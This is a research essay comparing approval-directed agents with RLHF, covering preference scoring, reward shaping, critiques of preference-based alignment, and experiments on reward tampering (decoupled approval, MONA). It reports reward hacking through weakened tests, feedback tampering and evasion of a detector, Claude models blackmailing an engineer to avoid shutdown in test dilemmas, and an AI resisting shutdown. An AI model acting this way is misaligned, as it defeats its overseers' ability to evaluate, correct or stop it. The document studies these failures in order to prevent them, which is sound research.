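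RLHF also dropped a subtler part of Christiano's proposal, which the table leaves out. He had wanted Hugh's ratings to reflect how bad each result would be, so that Arthur would avoid a small risk of disaster. Scores fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula instead reflect how reliably people prefer one result to another. Suppose people compare the results of different journeys, and prefer a safe crossing to a detour 95% of the time and a detour to a collapsed bridge 99.9% of the time. The fitted scores will put the safe crossing about 2.9 points above the detour and the detour about 6.9 points above the collapse. An agent that maximizes its expected score will then drive across whenever it thinks the chance of collapse is below 30%.

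People who preferred the safe crossing so consistently may have cared very little about the time it saved. The formula can't account for how much they cared, because its only input from them is which result they chose. Christiano's other remedy, judging decisions by what the agent knew, would remove the error, but people who see only short clips can't apply it.

### Why approval is not reward

Suppose a robot is three steps from its goal and has 20 steps to reach it. The task ends when the robot arrives. A judge gives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step back, which is a sensible way to approve of actions.

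If the robot maximizes each rating separately, it steps forward every time and reaches the goal after three steps. If it maximizes the total, walking straight to the goal is a poor plan, because that earns only 3 points, while pacing back and forth for all 20 steps earns 10. The best possible total is 11. The robot can get it by pacing for 16 steps and then walking to the goal, or by pacing for 18 and ending one step short of the goal, so the ratings don't favor the plan that finishes.

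The judge's ratings are correct. A step towards the goal is good because of where it leads, so its rating already includes the expected benefit of arriving. An agent that adds up these ratings counts that benefit again at every forward step. It can also walk away from the goal and collect the same ratings again on the way back. A reward in the usual sense would be 1 for arriving and 0 for the steps before that, and maximizing the total would then be right.

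Giving less weight to later ratings solves the problem only if the weight drops sharply with each step. Without a time limit, a robot one step from the goal will still turn back unless each rating is worth less than about 62% of the one before it. Reinforcement learners that plan far ahead usually reduce the weight by a few percent per step at most.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to steer a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal indefinitely.

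The 2017 experiments show the helpful side of the same effect. In the racing game Enduro, a program that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns a reward to learn from. The human judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better than a standard learner trained on the game's real score. On the robot tasks, 1,400 computer-generated comparisons gave slightly better results than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested this happened because the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success. Rewards for early steps speed up learning because the agent doesn't have to discover for itself which steps matter, but they become a problem if the agent can collect them repeatedly without finishing the task.

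### When adding up the scores is safe

Pacing stops being attractive if the judge gives 0 for a step forward and −1 for a step back. The order of the ratings and the gap between them are the same as before, but the totals are very different:

| Plan | Total with ratings of 1 and 0 | Total with ratings of 0 and −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk straight to the goal | 3 | **0** |
| Pace for all 20 steps | 10 | −10 |
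| Pace for 16 steps, then walk to the goal | **11** | −8 |

Comparisons can't distinguish the two scales. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two totals, so adding 1 to every step's score in two clips of equal length doesn't change its prediction. People's choices may fit both scales equally well, and an accident of training can determine which one the agent gets. An agent that maximizes each rating separately behaves the same way with either scale.

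The second scale resembles what economists and computer scientists call regret. Knox and colleagues argue that people comparing clips usually judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, rather than how much reward it collects in the clip. In their example, each clip lasts two steps and every step has a reward of −1, so both clips total −2. In one clip, the agent makes the best possible progress. In the other, its choices put it 4 points behind the best plan, as would happen if it walked two steps away from its goal and needed two more to return. The usual model predicts that people will have no preference between the clips, but most people would prefer the first.

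The relevant quantity is the optimal advantage of an action, defined as

*A*\*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *V*\*(*s*)

*V*\*(*s*) is the total reward an agent can expect from situation *s* if it acts optimally. *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the total it can expect if it first takes action *a* and acts optimally afterwards. The advantage of *a* is *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) minus *V*\*(*s*), so it is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. An approval rating from a judge with perfect foresight could have the same form. The advantage is defined by the true expected reward, but a real overseer's rating depends on what they believe will happen, so it can be wrong.

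If people choose by regret, the standard method learns an approximation of *A*\* and treats it as a reward. Knox and colleagues proved that this would do no harm if the approximation were exact. Under the exact *A*\*, the best action in every situation scores 0, so the best possible future total is also 0 and no later action can make up for a bad one now. An agent that maximizes the total therefore behaves like one that takes the highest-scoring action each time.

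Errors in real approximations can give the best action in some situation a score slightly above 0. If the scores around a loop then add up to more than 0, an agent with no time limit can repeat the loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds. In 75 runs, maximizing the total gave a different result from maximizing each score separately. Predictions based on the loops were right about which would do better in 73 of these, and in the other two both agents were nearly optimal.

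Knox and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They included clips that continued after the task had ended and fixed the reward at 0 for every step after the end. Comparisons with these clips gave the other scores a reference point and moved the best score in each situation closer to 0, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues suggested that similar trouble may partly explain why researchers often make every training run the same length. The 2017 experiments did this too, but the stated reason was that ending a run when the robot falls over gives the agent a hint about its task.

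The grid-world experiments used artificial preferences generated from the regret model, so they show what happens if people choose by regret but not whether they do. In earlier work with real human preferences, Knox and colleagues had found that the regret model fitted better. Knox and colleagues concluded that, in practice, acting directly on the learned advantage is simpler and more reliable than treating it as a reward. In 2009, Knox and Stone had recommended much the same for the trainer's signal.

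### Paying an agent for getting close

Marklund and colleagues studied a worse version of the mistake. They assumed that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the reward they expect after it ends. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream for their health, and an assistant that infers they like vegetables has mistaken a means for an end.

Their example has three states. The agent usually waits in a common state, which has a reward of 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move to the final goal, which has a large reward *M*. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

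Suppose *M* is 100 and ε is 1%. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps waiting, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward model mistakenly assigns the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because people were pleased to see the agent get that far. Under this model, always moving on earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this example.

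Marklund and colleagues modeled the learned reward as a mixture of the true reward and the value of each state, with a weight β on the value. They proved that however small β is, the agent gets stuck if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. They also proved that the standard method can learn value instead of reward. If people compare single steps from the same starting point and choose as the researchers assumed, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. The agent then gets stuck at an ε of 1% even if *M* is only slightly greater than 1.

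This doesn't contradict the result about advantages. A value function rewards the agent for being close to success, so the agent can keep collecting reward by staying there. An exact advantage function penalizes the agent for failing to go on and gives no reward for being close. Both functions rank the possible next steps the same way, so an agent that chooses each step only by that ranking has no reason to linger.

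The theorem about slight confusion applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expected their definition of slight confusion to be too strict for most real cases. But they found similar behaviour in earlier experiments with learned rewards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People had favoured progress up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him.

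They also imagined an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts with the patient resisting a compulsion for a minute and builds up to longer periods. If the AI's reward model gave these early successes a high score in themselves, the AI could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by curing the patient, who would then stop coming. In another example, people who want an AI to shut down reward each step it takes towards doing so. The AI might then stay on so that it could keep taking such steps.

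All these failures require an agent that adds up judgements over time. A chatbot trained on each reply's score separately can't raise that score by repeating the same kind of progress in a later turn, but it can still exploit a rater's mistakes within a reply.

### Agents that take many steps

By 2025 and 2026, AI companies were also training language models to carry out long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The model might take dozens or hundreds of actions before it finishes, searching the code, editing files, running the tests, reading the errors and trying again. A common way to train such an agent is to score the finished work, for example by checking whether the tests pass, and then use reinforcement learning to make all the steps that led to a good score more likely.

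Unlike the one-response case, this training gives one score to a long series of actions, so an action gets credit for whatever it makes possible later. The score also depends on what actually happened, so nobody has to foresee whether a particular step will help. In the terms of the 2014 proposal, the agent chooses its steps for their predicted outcome, and only the outcome is judged.

Suppose a coding agent, partway through a task, changes a test so that the test can't fail. A programmer reviewing that step would reject it. If the score depends only on the final test results, training makes the step more likely, along with the honest work around it. Developers can forbid this trick or protect the test files, but they have to think of it first, whereas someone reviewing each step only has to recognize it.

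Scoring only the outcome avoids the pacing problem because the agent gets no reward for getting close. But one score at the end of several hundred steps gives the agent little information about which steps helped. Developers may want to add ratings for progress along the way, and if the agent maximizes their total, pacing can become worthwhile again. In 2023, Knox and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty for language models that would learn from the long-term results of their replies. Developers would have to decide how much weight to give the future, but the usual way of fitting a reward to single replies produces the same scores whatever weight they choose.

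Developers can also rate each step by its expected benefit and train the agent on each step using only that step's rating, as Google DeepMind's MONA method does. This restores the 2014 rule for agents that take many steps, and again requires an overseer who can tell which steps are good before seeing how they turn out.

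## Whether critics mistook a design decision for a loss of ambition

The companies that trained chatbots with RLHF kept a human judge but dropped most of what Christiano relied on to make the judge's opinion worth following. Some critics conclude that AI researchers stopped asking what people value and settled for recording what people prefer. This criticism could be true of Christiano's proposal, of RLHF as companies use it, or of the field's general habits, and the evidence is different for each.

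### The case against preferences

The most thorough case comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They direct it at "the dominant practice of AI alignment", which they call preferentist, and they attribute four theses to it:

- People act, roughly, to get as much as they can of what they prefer, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
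- A rational agent maximizes expected utility, so designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI aligned with one person does whatever best satisfies that person's preferences.
- An AI aligned with many people does whatever best satisfies their combined preferences.

Few researchers defend all four, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that most approaches assume at least two. They mainly object that a preference only ranks one option above another, without giving the reasons. Philosophers call such a concept thin. A thick concept, such as honesty or health, both describes something and evaluates it.

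Suppose two people take the train instead of flying, one because planes pollute and the other because flying frightens them. If an airline introduces a clean electric plane, the first person will probably take it and the second won't. An assistant that has learned only that both people prefer trains to planes can't predict this difference.

Some options also can't be ranked. In an example from the paper, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better, but the options aren't equally good, since a small pay rise in the second country wouldn't decide the choice. A utility function can't represent this, because if it gives both options the same number, any improvement to one must make it the better option.

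Combining many people's preferences adds another problem. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that could write out copyrighted stories. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but not of whether a developer ought to provide such a model.

These critics don't want to return to idealized values. They accept that an AI could sometimes aim at what a person would want if better informed, but that aim doesn't help when someone's values change for reasons other than learning, as when a person takes up a new way of life or adapts to an oppressive one. They also find it far from clear how anyone would implement coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

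They would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. A good general-purpose assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others on the user's behalf.

### What later critics are aiming at

Several critics have since made related arguments. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, writes about "most AI systems deployed at scale". Li contrasts revealed preferences, which people show by what they choose, with ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. Developers train on revealed preferences and tend to assume that the result will match people's values.

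*The Specification Trap* (2025) criticizes "the four dominant paradigms in AI alignment", including RLHF. It describes raters' rankings as records of which output a person clicked in a specific context. A reward model can learn to predict these clicks, but the pattern it learns is "a statistical construct, not a normative one". Between training rounds, the system also has no ongoing connection to the values behind the clicks.

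Raters' clicks may not even reflect their preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on "current RLHF practice", argues that raters often have no settled view on complex questions about values. Suppose 100 raters split evenly between two replies. Each half may firmly prefer its choice, or all 100 may be guessing, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives the two replies equal scores either way. Asking the same people again a week later would help distinguish these cases, because firm raters would repeat their answers while guessers would match their earlier answer only about half the time. The paper similarly proposes measuring how much a person's answer means by how consistent their attitude is.

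Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that "aligning AI to aggregated human preferences is the wrong target". People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they tend to reward agreement when they rate particular answers. Kazeev and Phan would train AI to be competent and to adapt to different cultures, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They also reject CEV because its standard is still what people would want, so a CEV system would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity would welcome some kindly deceptions.

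Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common the problem is. They read 94 papers on value alignment to describe "the dominant paradigm of value in AI research". They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant.

These figures have two weaknesses. Smart and colleagues found the papers by searching for work citing four well-known papers, including Christiano's 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper, so work on training from preferences was bound to be common. The people who classified the papers also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, compared with about 67% if each had answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers. The result for preferences is firmer, with about 86% agreement.

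For three of these critiques, the references show which of Christiano's writings the critics were using:

| Critics | What they criticize | Work by Christiano that they cite | What they want instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | The field's theory and practice, including RLHF | The 2017 paper and two 2015 posts on learning values | Negotiated standards for each social role |
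| Kazeev and Phan | RLHF and efforts to match AI to different groups' preferences | The 2017 paper | Competence within fixed limits |
| Smart and colleagues | The research literature on value alignment | The 2017 paper | Accounts of values from anthropology and other social sciences |

None of the three cites the 2014 proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the 2015 posts, mostly to support their own case. They take their distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning from one post, and the other is about the easy goal inference problem.

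### The charge against the 2014 proposal

Christiano's agent, Arthur, predicts the rating that Hugh, the overseer, would give a plan after hours of thought, so it doesn't treat quick choices as values. Hugh can use any thick concept in reaching that rating, and can mark a plan down because it is dishonest or unkind, even if he would enjoy the result. Random checks also keep Arthur informed of what Hugh currently thinks, which partly answers the complaint about a live connection.

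The proposal has more in common with the critics' own ideas than the word "approval" suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems that pursue consistent preferences within one context but have no preference about which context comes next. Arthur similarly ignores the ratings it could earn later.

Two of the critics' objections still apply. Hugh has to express his judgement as a number between 0 and 1, which can't show that two options are incomparable. He can work around this by giving the highest rating to an action such as explaining both options and letting him choose. The second objection is harder to avoid. If Hugh still wants to ruin a rival after careful thought, Arthur will help him, whereas an assistant bound by publicly negotiated standards would refuse.

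The critics therefore disagree with Christiano about who should have authority over an AI, not about ambition. Approval was Christiano's way of reaching idealized values without having to define them first.

### What "short-term preferences" meant

Even people who followed Christiano's work closely underestimated how ambitious his goal was. He often wrote that an AI should satisfy its user's "short-term preferences", by which he meant preferences on reflection, or what the user would say after good deliberation. But the phrase sounds like it refers to preferences as elicited, or what the user says when asked.

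Wei Dai, who had often discussed these ideas with Christiano, recorded the misunderstanding in 2019 in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification, the fuller name of Christiano's iterated amplification). According to the list, "preferences" in Christiano's writing usually means a person's "actual" preferences, not the ones they would state or endorse now. An actual preference could be what the person would conclude after thinking for a long time with good AI assistants, if that is a good way to find out.

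A comment on *List of resolved confusions about IDA* uses a chess program to explain short-term preferences on reflection. The program's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the next move that looks best at first glance, and its short-term preference on reflection is the next move it would choose after searching through a great many continuations. "Short-term" means that the choice concerns only the next move, regardless of how much thought goes into it.

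Dai and others had worked this out in a long exchange with Christiano about whether an AI could acquire as much influence for its user as a rival AI could acquire for itself. One participant, IssaRice, listed six ways a preference could be "short" or "long". Another worried that an AI serving short-term preferences would give people sweets and junk food, since people like the taste and avoid such food only for the sake of the future. Christiano replied that he ranked near-term events partly by their later consequences. He was usually thinking of things like staying in control, being well informed and acquiring resources.

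He also explained that the elicited reading couldn't be right because users often can't tell whether they are in control of a situation. Suppose an AI runs a company's accounts and shows the owner a reassuring monthly summary. Asked whether she is in control, the owner says yes, but she would say no if she knew that the summary left out half the transactions. An AI that cares whether she is really in control has to go by the second answer.

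Christiano caused some of the confusion himself. He told Dai that he didn't use "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably, and that he had only used "narrow" to distinguish two kinds of value learning. Dai then quoted Christiano's post on act-based agents, which uses "narrow" for short-term preferences. Christiano agreed that this contradicted what he had just said and apologized.

The correction makes the proposal more ambitious but also riskier, because it exposes the proposal to difficulties that idealized values had always faced. Dai pointed out that an AI that follows preferences on reflection might resist its user's attempt to shut it down if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that an agent's willingness to accept correction depends on the user's preferences on reflection, and he suggested that designers might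 want to enforce that willingness anyway as a precaution. He also accepted that a particular process of reflection might fail to find someone's actual preferences, for example by making the person selfish.

### The charge against RLHF and the field

The charge of lost ambition fits RLHF better than it fits approval-directed agents, because RLHF uses the preferences raters express, not idealized ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as a technique that all the leading AI companies use. In a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, the InstructGPT paper acknowledges matching the model to the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not to any broader notion of human values.

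Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, however, think that both supporters and critics misdescribe RLHF. Raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not which reply they would personally like to receive, and the system learns to approximate those standards from their choices. RLHF as companies use it therefore already teaches norms for the role of an assistant, even though its developers call them preferences.

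This is a good reply to the claim that RLHF abandoned values, but it doesn't show that the raters' judgements are reflective. A rater who prefers the more flattering of two replies to a business plan may sincerely be trying to judge which is more helpful. They might change their mind after a day spent checking the figures, but the reward model is trained on their original choice.

The evidence for the field as a whole is mixed. Some researchers have deliberately postponed questions about values. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which OpenAI researchers assumed they could make a superhuman AI researcher safe enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling what human values are. This resembles Christiano's plan to let better overseers deal with the hard questions later. But researchers who use "values" and "preferences" interchangeably without ever explaining why haven't made a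 design decision. The survey suggests that this is common, at least in papers that build on RLHF.

The phrase "loss of ambition" is also misleading because the field never had a working method for finding idealized values that it could give up. CEV was never a training method, and researchers who used preference comparisons in 2017 were replacing hand-written reward functions, such as the score in a video game.

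### What a promise to improve later is worth

Critics can still say that people should judge a method by what it does, whatever Christiano intended. If approval leads to reflective values only after several further steps that nobody takes, society gets approval-directed agents without the reflective values.

Christiano's account strengthens this reply. In the exchange with Dai, he explained that he did not intend approval-direction to exceed its overseer's abilities. He saw it as one possible component of IDA. Without the AI help that IDA would give the overseer, a system trained on a hurried contractor's approval remains limited by what that contractor can judge. His plans show that he had not lowered his aims, but they don't improve the chatbots people use today.

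Christiano wanted AI assistants to help a human judge, but developers have often used AI to replace the judge. Smart and colleagues describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which language models replace human raters because people are expensive, slow or unreliable. This lowers the cost of each judgement without making any person think harder about the answer.

One way to avoid relying on promises is to require reflection from the start. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes allowing an AI's way of acting only if the user, looking back at the end, still supports what happened. This would rule out an assistant that kept someone scrolling all night and left them regretting it in the morning. But later opinions aren't always wiser, and an assistant that gradually persuaded its user that scrolling all night was a good life would meet the requirement.

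### Training on written values

Since 2025, Anthropic has made much more use of written values. It trains its Claude models partly on a constitution of about 20,000 words, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, call "a detailed description of Anthropic’s intentions for Claude’s values and behavior". An interview with one of its lead authors (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*) covers the constitution's use in both supervised learning, where a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning.

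*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested what such training adds. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their alignment training had consisted of ordinary RLHF conversations without tools. On three tests using such dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

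The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting the examples with the preference model from RLHF worked even less well, apparently because its scores were inaccurate in such situations. This is a real case of the problem with Yudkowsky's barrels, since a predictor of approval that had worked for chats was unreliable in a new setting.

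Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics reduced the rate to about 3%. The largest set of temptations reduced it to about 1%. A set less than a twentieth that size did about as well, using examples in which the AI faced no temptation itself but advised a user who had an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted each answer in the smaller set, compared it with the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it to fit. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate rose to 19%.

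In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results support the view that reasons carry over to new situations better than verdicts alone, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would expect. They are weaker evidence about whose values an AI should have. Almost everyone who thinks about it objects to blackmail, so a model's passing these tests doesn't settle any question on which people seriously disagree.

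In one respect, training on a constitution is a return to values, because the text names them and gives reasons. But these values are what a particular company's staff and advisers concluded, not idealized values in the sense of CEV, since nobody extrapolates what humanity would want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard constitutional methods as a step towards their own approach, because the target is openly a set of principles, but they would want everyone affected to have a say in those principles.

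The method also extends approval by restoring some of the deliberation that RLHF dropped, because the people who wrote the constitution had far longer to think than a rater comparing two replies. The constitution lists several Claude models among its contributors, which recalls Christiano's suggestion that Arthur could help Hugh define a better overseer. A model that works out how the text applies to a new case is doing something close to predicting what the people who wrote it would approve of.

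The main difference from the 2014 proposal is that people who write a constitution deliberate about principles in advance, while Hugh's deliberation, whether actual or only predicted by Arthur, concerns the particular action Arthur is about to take. In the rewriting step, Claude decided what the constitution's principles required. If Claude misreads a passage, its rewritten answers can teach the misreading to the next model unless a person notices.

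The rest of the training also still uses approval. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning and wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. They say that making rewards consistent with the constitution is still an unsolved problem.

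## Whether judging single actions stops an AI from manipulating its judge

Even if a company writes down its values well, someone has to judge whether an AI lives up to them, and the AI could score well by influencing that judge. Christiano argued in 2014 that an approval-directed agent wouldn't try to influence its overseer, because it considers only how the overseer would rate the action it is about to take. Researchers at DeepMind later tested this idea on trained systems and found that agents trained on the approval of single actions did not seek out chances to distort their ratings, but some took chances they came across.

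### What the claim covers

Suppose Hugh oversees an AI research assistant and rates its work each week using a checklist. In the first week, the assistant can either do research, which Hugh would rate 0.8, or make the checklist less demanding, which he would find slightly odd and rate 0.6. But the easier checklist would raise his ratings of the assistant's research from 0.8 to 1 for the next ten weeks.

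If training rewards the total score, rewriting the checklist is the better plan. It scores 0.6 + 10 × 1 = 10.6 over the eleven weeks, while steady research scores 11 × 0.8 = 8.8. Myopic optimization trains each action only on its own score, so it favors research (0.8) over rewriting the checklist (0.6), and the ten easy weeks make no difference.

This protection depends on how Hugh rates the rewrite, because myopic optimization removes only what an action gains by changing later ratings. If he likes short checklists and rates the rewrite 0.9, even the myopic assistant will rewrite the checklist, because the manipulation now gets a higher rating immediately. If he rates it 0.8, the assistant has no reason to prefer either action, and its choice will depend on habits from its earlier training.

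### Judging by the present Hugh or the future one

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski described approval-directed agents as one of several responses to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of earning the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learners such as AIXI, which had a reason to seize Hugh's keyboard, have what Demski called the easy problem of wireheading. Designers can avoid it by building an agent that evaluates plans with its current utility function. That function would assign no value to a plan to rewrite it so that everything gets top marks.

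The hard problem appears when the utility function refers to a person's opinion. An AI that wants Hugh to be pleased with the result can change the result or manipulate Hugh. Demski answered that approval-directed agents maximize a human's approval of individual actions and don't plan to maximize approval overall.

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, considers an AI with a plan to brainwash Hugh. If the plan worked, Hugh would then fully approve of it, but he would be appalled by it now. An agent that evaluates the plan by Hugh's present opinion rejects it for the same reason that the other agent refuses to rewrite its utility function.

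In practice, a rating often arrives after the action. In one version of Christiano's proposal, Hugh could type in his rating of an action at any later time. An action that changed Hugh before he rated it could improve its own rating, and an agent could benefit from this without caring about any later action. To get Hugh's opinion as he is now, designers have to collect it before the action can affect him, predict it, or otherwise separate the action from the rating.

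### Rating a different action from the one taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to separate the action an agent takes from the action its overseer rates. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes one, and sends the other to the overseer as a query. Training uses only the rating of the query. The simplest safeguard would be for a person to rate every proposal before the agent carries it out, but the agent would then have to wait for each rating.

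Let δ(*k*) be the overseer's true approval of the query *k*, and let *c*(*a*) be the amount by which the action taken, *a*, distorts the next rating. Then:

observed rating = δ(*k*) + *c*(*a*)

In ordinary training the two actions are the same, so the agent learns to maximize δ(*a*) + *c*(*a*), and a large enough distortion can outweigh the overseer's real opinion. With independent draws, the average distortion is the same for every query, so it raises all the ratings equally and doesn't change which action gets the highest rating.

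For example, suppose an agent can either work, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10. With decoupled approval, if the agent presses the button a tenth of the time, this adds an average of 1 to the ratings of both actions. Queries about working then average 2 and queries about the button average 1, so training favours working even though the agent sometimes tampers and the overseer never notices.

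Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor represented the feedback, so the agent could change its own feedback by pushing or throwing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They tried both main families of reinforcement learning: Q-learning, which estimates a score for each action, and policy gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely the agent is to take each action.

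| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | **6%** | 13.7 |
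| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward | **6%** | **14.8** |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes, so decoupled approval with policy gradients did as well as anyone could expect.

The two methods that rated the action taken were myopic but not decoupled, so they test Christiano's claim most directly. As the claim predicts, their agents didn't take a detour to reach the blocks, and tampered only when the blocks lay on their way to the apples. They would throw a block, get the high rating, and go back to collecting apples. But myopia didn't stop them from tampering when a single action was enough to do it.

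The tampering detector did worse than either form of approval, including decoupled approval, which didn't depend on recognizing tampering. The detector was accurate on agents it hadn't been used to train, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

An important limitation of these results is that the approval came from a network that had already learned the task with the secure reward. Real overseers would be less accurate, and decoupling might make them even less accurate, since they would have to judge actions the agent never took.

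The guarantee also assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise the ratings only of queries about themselves "self-aggrandizing", and acknowledge that they break this assumption. Much of human persuasion works this way. A bribe might lead Hugh to rate everything more highly, but a clever speech in favour of giving clever speeches would raise his ratings of speeches in particular. Decoupled approval therefore protects better against an AI that breaks the scoring system than against one that persuades its judge with bad arguments.

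### How MONA divides reward hacking

Five years later, another group at Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. *MONA* cites Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar aim and divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, an agent takes one undesired action that gets a high reward, such as flattering Hugh in a report. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, such as rewriting Hugh's checklist and then handing in sloppy work. Each step is necessary for the high total reward but not sufficient by itself.

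Farquhar and colleagues expected multi-step hacks to be harder to catch than single-step ones. There are many more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A long sequence can also take the agent into situations that no human understands well enough to tell whether a high reward comes from a brilliant strategy or from an error in the reward.

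An ordinary reinforcement learner in situation *s*ᵢ chooses action *a*ᵢ to maximize the expected value of

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + γ*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + γ²*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂, *a*ᵢ₊₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. MONA replaces this with

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the action, and *r*ᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but it gets credit for an early step only if the overseer can see why the step is useful. The overseer doesn't have to recognize a hack to prevent it, because an overseer who sees no point in an action gives it little approval, whatever the agent might have gained from it later.

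Farquhar and colleagues also proved a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. An ordinary learner has this incentive over every situation and reward from the present step to the end of the task, whereas a MONA agent has it only over the present situation, reward and approval.

By the theorem, a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its overseer's opinion of the action it is taking, and Farquhar and colleagues wrote that it could do so by making a human rater expect good results. It no longer has an incentive to prepare for high approval later. The proof follows almost immediately from a diagram in which nothing that happens after an action affects the action's approval, so in practice the guarantee depends on whether designers can build a system that matches the diagram.

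### An agent that writes its own tests

In the main experiment with language models, an AI helped set the standard for its own work. Programmers often write tests, each consisting of an input and the correct output, before they write a program. If the AI writes both the tests and the program, it can make the program easier to write by writing bad tests.

Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and a cleaned-up set of basic Python problems. Each problem took two steps:

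1. The model read a description of the problem and wrote ten tests. A second language model scored them from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. It had no instructions to check whether the tests covered the whole problem.
2. The model wrote a program. Its score, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of its own tests the program passed, with a small penalty for long programs.

Gemini could already solve many such problems, which would have left training little to improve. The researchers therefore told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions. They noted that this unusual starting point probably affected what the model tried during training.

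They trained one version with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, each with ten different random seeds. Both versions received the same scores, but ordinary training also credited the program's score to the tests that came before it, while MONA credited each step only with its own score.

The ordinary version learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about counting items in a list, it might test only empty lists, for which the answer is always 0, and then write a program that always returns 0. Its observed score rose above the MONA version's, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept aside, while MONA's programs did better on them. Both versions produced the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

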